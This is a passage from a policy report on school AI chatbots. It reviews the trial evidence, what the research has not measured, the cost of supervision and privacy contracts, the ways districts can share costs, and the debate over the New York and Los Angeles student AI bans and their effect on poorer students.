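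The best evidence that higher achievers use chatbots more comes from the attendance records in Nigeria, where the pattern appeared only after the program began. Students who volunteered had slightly higher marks than their classmates in one term and lower marks in the next, so willingness to try the chatbot had no clear link to achievement. Schools may therefore be able to keep weaker students involved by following up when they miss sessions.

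VoxDev's *Using edtech in the classroom* reviews trials of learning software and reports that teachers often use it too little or unevenly unless somebody oversees them. The reasons include brief training, devices shared between grades, and timetables with no protected time for practice. These problems are likely to be worse in schools that are short of money.

### What researchers have not measured

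By the end of June 2026, the Stanford team's collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and Walker and colleagues judged that only 52 of them, about 3 percent, could reliably test cause and effect. For the November 2026 review, the team started with 868 papers added since the previous review. Of these, 201 were randomized trials or comparable studies, 97 went to human reviewers, and 32 passed. An AI model did the first screening and may have rejected some good papers.

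Evidence from American schools is especially thin. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the team's previous review, published in March, found no strong study of American schoolchildren using AI. The November review added five. Most of the new studies took place at colleges, and the team found no evidence yet on whether gains last.

The review's tables leave out the Nigerian trial and both Ghanaian trials of Rori. The team searches mainly one preprint server, so it may miss work published elsewhere. It might also have excluded the Nigerian trial and the first Ghanaian one because many of their students did not take the final test. A district that reads only the review's 52 studies will therefore miss the most favorable evidence from poor schools.

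Walker and colleagues report little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality, and they don't count how many studies measured effects by income. None of the 52 summaries in their tables includes a result by family income or school funding. The closest is a result for lower-tier schools in Taiwan. Some of the full papers may contain such results, since the title of one Coursemojo study mentions equity.

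Outside the review, the Nigerian researchers compared students by household wealth, using an index that included computers, internet access and parents' education, but only among students at public schools with computer labs. None of the trials described above was designed to compare the same chatbot in rich and poor schools, as the gap calculation requires.

Companies also have a stake in much of the evidence. Google helped run the Sierra Leone trial, Rising Academies built Rori and helped evaluate it, and Google's charitable arm helped fund the Stanford review. Companies have less reason to publicize trials in which their products fail, although their involvement doesn't make these results wrong.

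### Whether ordinary schools could supervise as closely

The trials had more adult supervision than most schools can provide. In Turkey, a teacher and a second member of staff attended every session with the chatbots to keep students off other websites. The British trial had the strictest supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by researchers from Google and the math platform Eedi, describes this trial with 165 students at five secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it. They approved 76.4 percent of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

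A poor school could not have tutors read every message. If checking each reply took 20 seconds, a session with 15 replies would need 5 minutes of a tutor's time. For 300 students with two sessions a week, that comes to 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. The high approval rate suggests that a school could check only a sample, but the trial didn't test that. The tutors would still have made larger changes to three or four of the 15 replies in a session.

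The Nigerian program would be easier to copy because one teacher can supervise about 30 students. If an American school paid a teacher $45 an hour for 18 hours of training and three hours of sessions a week over a 36-week school year, the wages would come to $5,670, or $189 per student. That is more than the $132.50 per student that a district of 800 students spends on chatbot oversight in the earlier budget with a free license. Much of the cost comes from holding the sessions after school, when the school has to pay extra for the teacher's time.

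Ghana's study halls and Sierra Leone's math lessons avoided most of that cost because the sessions took place during the school day. A school that already staffs a study hall could do the same, although the teacher would still need training and the school would need enough working devices. The Ghanaian trial suggests that a teacher who mostly solves technical problems may be enough when the software sets the work and gives hints. With a plain chatbot, the teacher also has to notice who is copying answers, which is much harder with thirty screens in the room.

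## Ways to share, reduce or avoid the cost

By the earlier budget, a district with 800 students needs about $106,000 a year for oversight and training even when the chatbot is free. The district can split the work with other districts, get somebody else to pay, or limit its use of chatbots so that there is less to oversee.

### Shared privacy agreements

The privacy contract is the easiest part to share, because a vendor can make every district the same promises about student data. Sequeira reports that the California Student Privacy Alliance has written an agreement that follows the state's student privacy laws, and that the alliance keeps a searchable database of the vendors that have signed it. Once a vendor has settled terms with one district, it can offer them to every other district in the state, and each can accept by signing a short form.

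If a district uses 20 products and a lawyer who charges $250 an hour spends six hours on each contract, the bill is $30,000. If an office manager paid $45 an hour can instead look up each vendor and sign the form in half an hour, the 20 contracts cost $450. The agreement covers only privacy, so a vendor in the database may still sell a chatbot that gives away answers or responds badly to a student in crisis. But a small district gains protections it could not have negotiated itself.

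The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a US teachers' union, now offers a national version through its training center, the National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft signed in September 2026, when the union was still negotiating with OpenAI. Under the agreement, a company may not train models on student data, apart from some safety data, and must report a breach within 72 hours, according to Sparks. It also may not offer students companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Districts can add the terms to their current Microsoft contracts without renegotiating them, K-12 Dive reported. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed in November and that the terms apply to its existing agreements with districts.

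The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires each company to give every district a simple way to request the same protections. A district with 800 students can therefore get them, provided someone there knows it can ask.

The agreement lets companies remove identifying details from usage data and then use it to improve products. Researchers have found that AI models can often work out who wrote an anonymous text from background facts and writing style, though nobody has tested this on student data. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate, said in AFT's announcement that districts can end agreements and seek damages. A small district without a lawyer is unlikely to sue Microsoft, but it would benefit if a large district sued and the company changed its practice everywhere.

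### Approved lists and regional agencies

A state can also test products itself and publish a list of those that pass. Testing a chatbot with 600 conversations takes about 30 hours, as calculated earlier. If a state did this once for 300 districts, it would save almost 9,000 hours per product. It could repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. Connecticut tried a small version of this in 2025, when seven districts used state-approved AI tools in grades 7 to 12.

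Most states offer weaker support. The Southern Regional Education Board's checklist, for example, helps a district decide what to ask a vendor, but each district still has to question vendors itself. Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026), a newsletter from an education consultancy, urges state agencies to build up districts' buying skills and use their own size to influence what vendors sell.

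Even a well-staffed review may leave out important checks. New York City has a portal where teachers can see which tools the district has approved, but the district reviews them only for privacy and security, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The district says it still has to build the capacity to check for bias and effects on learning.

Regional service agencies can help districts share work that a list can't cover. New York State has 37 of them, called BOCES, which run joint programs for nearby districts. The state refunds part of what districts spend on these programs and gives poorer districts a larger share. Suppose 20 districts with 800 students each hire such an agency, and two-thirds of each district's $90,000 fixed cost is for work they can share, such as legal and security reviews. Each district would pay $3,000 toward the shared work and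 $30,000 for its own accounts and local tests. Its fixed cost would fall from $112.50 to $41.25 per student.

An agency would save even more on night cover. One person on call for all 20 districts would cost each of them about $1,100 a year instead of $22,000, or $1.40 per student instead of $27. That person would need families' phone numbers and authority to send help in every district, so the districts would have to agree to this in advance. Joint training would save much less, because most of its cost is pay for teachers' time.

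The agency has to find a lawyer and a security specialist, which may be hard in rural regions. The districts also have to choose the same few products, or the agency has to do 20 separate reviews. Districts that already buy buses, special education or payroll services together have some practice at this.

### Buying and training for a whole state or country

A state can also buy one chatbot for all its districts. In 2024 New Hampshire agreed to pay Khan Academy $2.3 million in federal money so that districts could use Khanmigo free in grades 5 to 12. The state had roughly 100,000 public school students in those grades, so it paid about $23 for each, compared with a list price of $35. As in the California State University contract, a large buyer got a low price. But the license is a small part of a small district's costs, so if the state leaves oversight to districts, small districts still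 have to cover most of the cost themselves.

Estonia's AI Leap program, which began in September 2025, planned to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 access to chatbots and to train 3,000 teachers. The government expected to spend about €3 million in the first year, or roughly €130 for each student and teacher. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure*, Estonia, Singapore and Finland all require systematic teacher preparation before they introduce new technology in schools.

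Estonia has 1.3 million people and one education ministry, while the United States has about 13,000 school districts that mostly choose their own tools. A state with a similar population, such as Maine, would be a fairer comparison. A national program also makes every school depend on the same few suppliers, although a government can negotiate better terms with OpenAI than a single school can.

### Government money

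In July 2025 the US Department of Education sent schools a letter confirming that they may spend existing federal grants on AI, for purposes such as teaching materials and tutoring. The letter provided no new money, so any Title I funds spent on AI are unavailable for other help for students.

A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the federal government assess whether a district is ready before giving it money for AI, and fund regional centers that help districts prepare. The assessment could favor districts that already have trained teachers. To counter this, the memo proposes giving more help to districts with less capacity, which works only if the help arrives before the deadline for spending the money.

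The memo also proposes contracts in which at least 40 percent of the vendor's payment depends on students' results. This would protect districts from paying in full for software that nobody uses, and the memo cites an estimate that 65 percent of education software licenses go unused. But a district with 800 students that pays $10 each for Khanmigo would hold back only $3,200, and measuring the results properly could cost more than that, so such contracts suit a state or a large district better.

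Federal officials disagree about how much technology schools should use. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that President Trump signed an order in 2025 to spread AI through schools, while the surgeon general's office recommended in May 2026 that schools limit screen time. Seven states passed laws on school devices and digital tools in their latest sessions. Such laws can add work without funding it. Ohio, for instance, required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. The state wrote a model policy that districts could copy, which saves small districts the drafting but doesn't train their teachers.

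### Money from companies and donors

Companies and foundations pay for some of the training that governments don't. The largest example is the AFT's academy. Three AI companies have promised it $23 million over five years. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Fortune (2025). The academy held its first training session in New York in March 2026, and the AFT plans at least two more centers.

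The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country, and its funding works out to $57.50 for each. At $45 an hour, that would cover about 77 minutes of a teacher's time, while paying a teacher for six hours of training would cost $270. The academy can therefore pay for trainers and materials, but districts will have to pay teachers for their hours, or teachers will have to attend unpaid.

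Critics worry about what the companies get in return. Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal* calls the academy a Trojan horse through which technology companies will gain lasting influence over public education. Weingarten, the AFT's president, regards the companies' money as a crucial investment at a time of federal cuts, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). She also sought out several companies so that training sessions could use any company's tools.

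The union has taken positions that its sponsors can't have welcomed. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI that elementary students use directly, and the privacy agreement binds two of the three companies that fund the academy. However, the academy calls its privacy standard a "seal of excellence", and the first two companies to receive the seal are among its funders. If either broke the agreement, the academy would have to withdraw the seal from one of its own funders. A separate, independently funded body could make that decision more easily.

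Training that uses only one company's product is more likely to make teachers dependent on that product. Anthropic's program with Teach For All, a network of teaching organizations, is expected to reach more than 100,000 teachers and alumni in 63 countries, and participants build classroom tools with Claude, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic Roll Outs Global AI Training Program for Teachers* (2026). Teachers in poor countries may have no other AI training available. The skills they learn will apply to any chatbot, but they would have to rebuild their tools if Claude became too expensive.

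State programs can depend on sponsors too. The nonprofit aiEDU, which trains teachers, works with the education departments of Ohio and Idaho, according to its *Mid-Year Impact Report* (2026). In June 2026, Google's charitable arm renewed its funding of aiEDU's training for several years. Smaller gifts often last less time, like the Oklahoma donations that lower Khanmigo's price for one school year.

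New York City, which has the strictest rule, forbids schools and staff to accept gifts from vendors, including free software that would otherwise cost money. A district that large can afford to buy what it wants, but a poor district with the same rule would have to do without. A poor district therefore has more reason to take the free product and ask for a written price before its teachers come to rely on it.

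### Using chatbots less

A district that gives chatbots only to staff doesn't need alerts, student accounts or tests of how a chatbot talks to children, but it still has to train teachers and protect the student data they handle. New York City lets teachers use approved AI tools to plan lessons but forbids them to use AI for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding which students to promote. Under a staff-only approach, students get no supervised practice, and in the Turkish trial of a general chatbot for teachers, the students of weaker teachers did worse.

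Schools can also limit chatbots to class time, with a teacher in the room. New York City is trying this in high schools with five products and at most 50,000 students, about 5 percent of its students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Each high school may have up to five such classes, and each student may join only one pilot. Students use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for up to 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a math practice tool, for up to 20 minutes, never as homework.

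Supervised use lets several classes share one set of laptops and removes the need for someone on call at night, but students get very little time with the chatbot. Fifteen minutes a week comes to nine hours over a 36-week school year, half of what students in the Nigerian program had in six weeks. Advocates of caution could reply that nine hours of attentive work may be worth more than a year of access that most students ignore.

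New York City and Los Angeles have also chosen to delay. On September 2, 2026, New York announced a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children. Hours later, Los Angeles announced its AI block on school devices, which covers every grade. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and softened their positions in 2023. In March 2026, New York proposed leaving most decisions about student use to teachers, but paused that plan after parents objected.

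A ban takes work, because companies have added AI to software that schools already own. New York is disabling AI features in 38 programs and will drop any program whose AI it can't switch off. At six hours each, checking 38 programs would cost a small district about $10,000. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, expects disputes over products that nobody thought of as AI when they wrote the rules.

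Large districts hope a delay will give them better evidence and better products. A New York coalition of students, parents, educators and experts will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, and any small district can read its report for free. But Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials admitted having little hard data on how much students used AI before the ban, so its effect will be difficult to measure. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group that wants schools to be cautious about AI, argues that restrictions push companies to remove harmful features. An 800-student district can't put that pressure on companies, but it will benefit if the large districts succeed.

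The table compares yearly costs per student for a district with 800 students and a free license. It assumes that staff-only use cuts the fixed cost to $30,000 and that two-thirds of any fixed cost can be shared among 20 districts. The ban row adds $10,000 for finding and disabling AI in students' software.

| Choice | Fixed cost | Training | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student chatbots, working alone | $112.50 | $18.00 | $2.00 | $132.50 |
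| Student chatbots, with shared work | $41.25 | $18.00 | $2.00 | $61.25 |
| Ban for students, staff still use AI | $50.00 | $18.00 | none | $68.00 |
| Staff use only, working alone | $37.50 | $18.00 | none | $55.50 |
| Staff use only, with shared work | $13.75 | $18.00 | none | $31.75 |

On these assumptions, a small district that shares the work can give students a chatbot for slightly less than it would pay to ban one by itself. This depends heavily on how much of the work carries over between districts. If only a third of it did, the figure in the second row would rise to about $97, well above the cost of the ban.

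### Whether a school ban protects poorer students

Dale reports that the Los Angeles ban doesn't stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own phones or computers, unless they sign in with a district account. Many poorer students can use AI this way. In the Pew survey described earlier, 52 percent of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 used ChatGPT, only ten points fewer than in richer households. For most of these students, a ban changes where they use a chatbot and removes any chance that a teacher will see the conversation.

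If a school blocks chatbots, students whose only computer belongs to the school lose all access. This may protect them. An effective block would have closed the route by which the girl in the lawsuit against Google allegedly reached Gemini. But if the school would otherwise have supervised its chatbot well, these students lose help that their classmates can still get at home.

Younger children are less likely to have phones, and ChatGPT's terms exclude those under 13, so a ban in elementary school probably prevents more use than it shifts elsewhere. By high school the reverse is likely. New York's ban, which stops at eighth grade, fits this pattern better than the Los Angeles ban, which covers every grade. New York also requires high school students to take two 45-minute lessons on AI, covering its risks and biases. The lessons total only 90 minutes, but they reach students who use chatbots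 on their own.

### Access, capacity or people

Advocates of access fear that poorer students will fall behind while schools hesitate. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise and once led Chicago's schools, told Education Week that middle- and upper-income children will learn to use AI whatever schools do, and that poor children in New York "will be the ones who will suffer." He wants schools to use AI thoughtfully and does not defend unsupervised access. Alberto Carvalho made a similar case for school laptops as superintendent in Los Angeles. He called the objections of parents who wanted less screen time "newly informed privilege," according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*.

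Others want schools to build capacity first. The Federation of American Scientists argues that past spending on school technology failed because districts bought products without preparing people to use them. Mulgrew supports New York's ban and wants teachers already trained in AI to examine the products before the city considers lifting the ban. Nathan Kriha of EdTrust, an advocacy group for students of color and students from low-income families, wants research and policy to come first, starting with how under-resourced schools are managing now. In *Equitable Implementation of AI in Schools*, Kriha (2026) also accepts that AI is already in schools, noting that 86 percent of students tried it in 2024–25.

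A third group would rather spend the money on people. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent, told Education Week that the district needs more nurses, therapists and teaching assistants, not AI. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argues that children need teachers and human connection to learn. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) reports that students and education advocates think schools short of money and staff feel pressure to adopt AI as a surface-level fix for problems it can't solve.

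Gonzalez, a teacher near Chicago, says Title I schools lack both AI tools and training. She would start by training interested teachers, which would cost less than training everyone and wouldn't force the rest to take part.

### The facts in dispute

These groups share a concern for poorer students but disagree about several facts, including whether students who are given a chatbot will use it. In two randomized trials of AI tutoring, 40 to 47 percent of students never opened the platform, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week, according to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Yet most students use general chatbots without any encouragement from school. Many poorer students therefore already have access to some chatbot, and they mostly lack an adult who follows up and a reason to use an AI tutor. This weakens both the case for simply handing out accounts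 and the hope that students will wait until schools are ready.

People also disagree about whether poor districts will ever be ready. RAND projected that 38 percent of high-poverty districts would still not have trained any teachers on AI by fall 2025. If a government made readiness a condition of funding, these districts would wait longest. Advocates of building capacity first can answer that poor districts are unready because nobody has paid to prepare them, and that free accounts don't change this.

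Nobody has measured how much a year's delay harms a student. Brizard assumes that skill with chatbots builds up over time, so late starters stay behind. Chatbots have become much easier to use since 2022, and a tenth-grader may pick up in a few weeks what a sixth-grader would have spent a year learning. But judging whether an answer is right takes subject knowledge, which is why the third group wants more teachers. The trials described earlier don't show whether late starters catch up, because they measured what students learned with chatbots over weeks or months, and none compared early starters with late ones.

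The groups also differ in whether schools could spend the money on something else. Microsoft's gift to the AFT academy can't pay for a school nurse, and a district saves nothing by refusing a free teacher account. If an 800-student district pays only for Khanmigo licenses, giving them up frees $8,000, perhaps a tenth of a counselor's salary and benefits. If the same district actually spends $106,000 on oversight and training, it could instead hire a third counselor and go from 400 students per counselor to 267, close to the recommended 250. That counselor could also read the alerts if the district later gave its students a chatbot.
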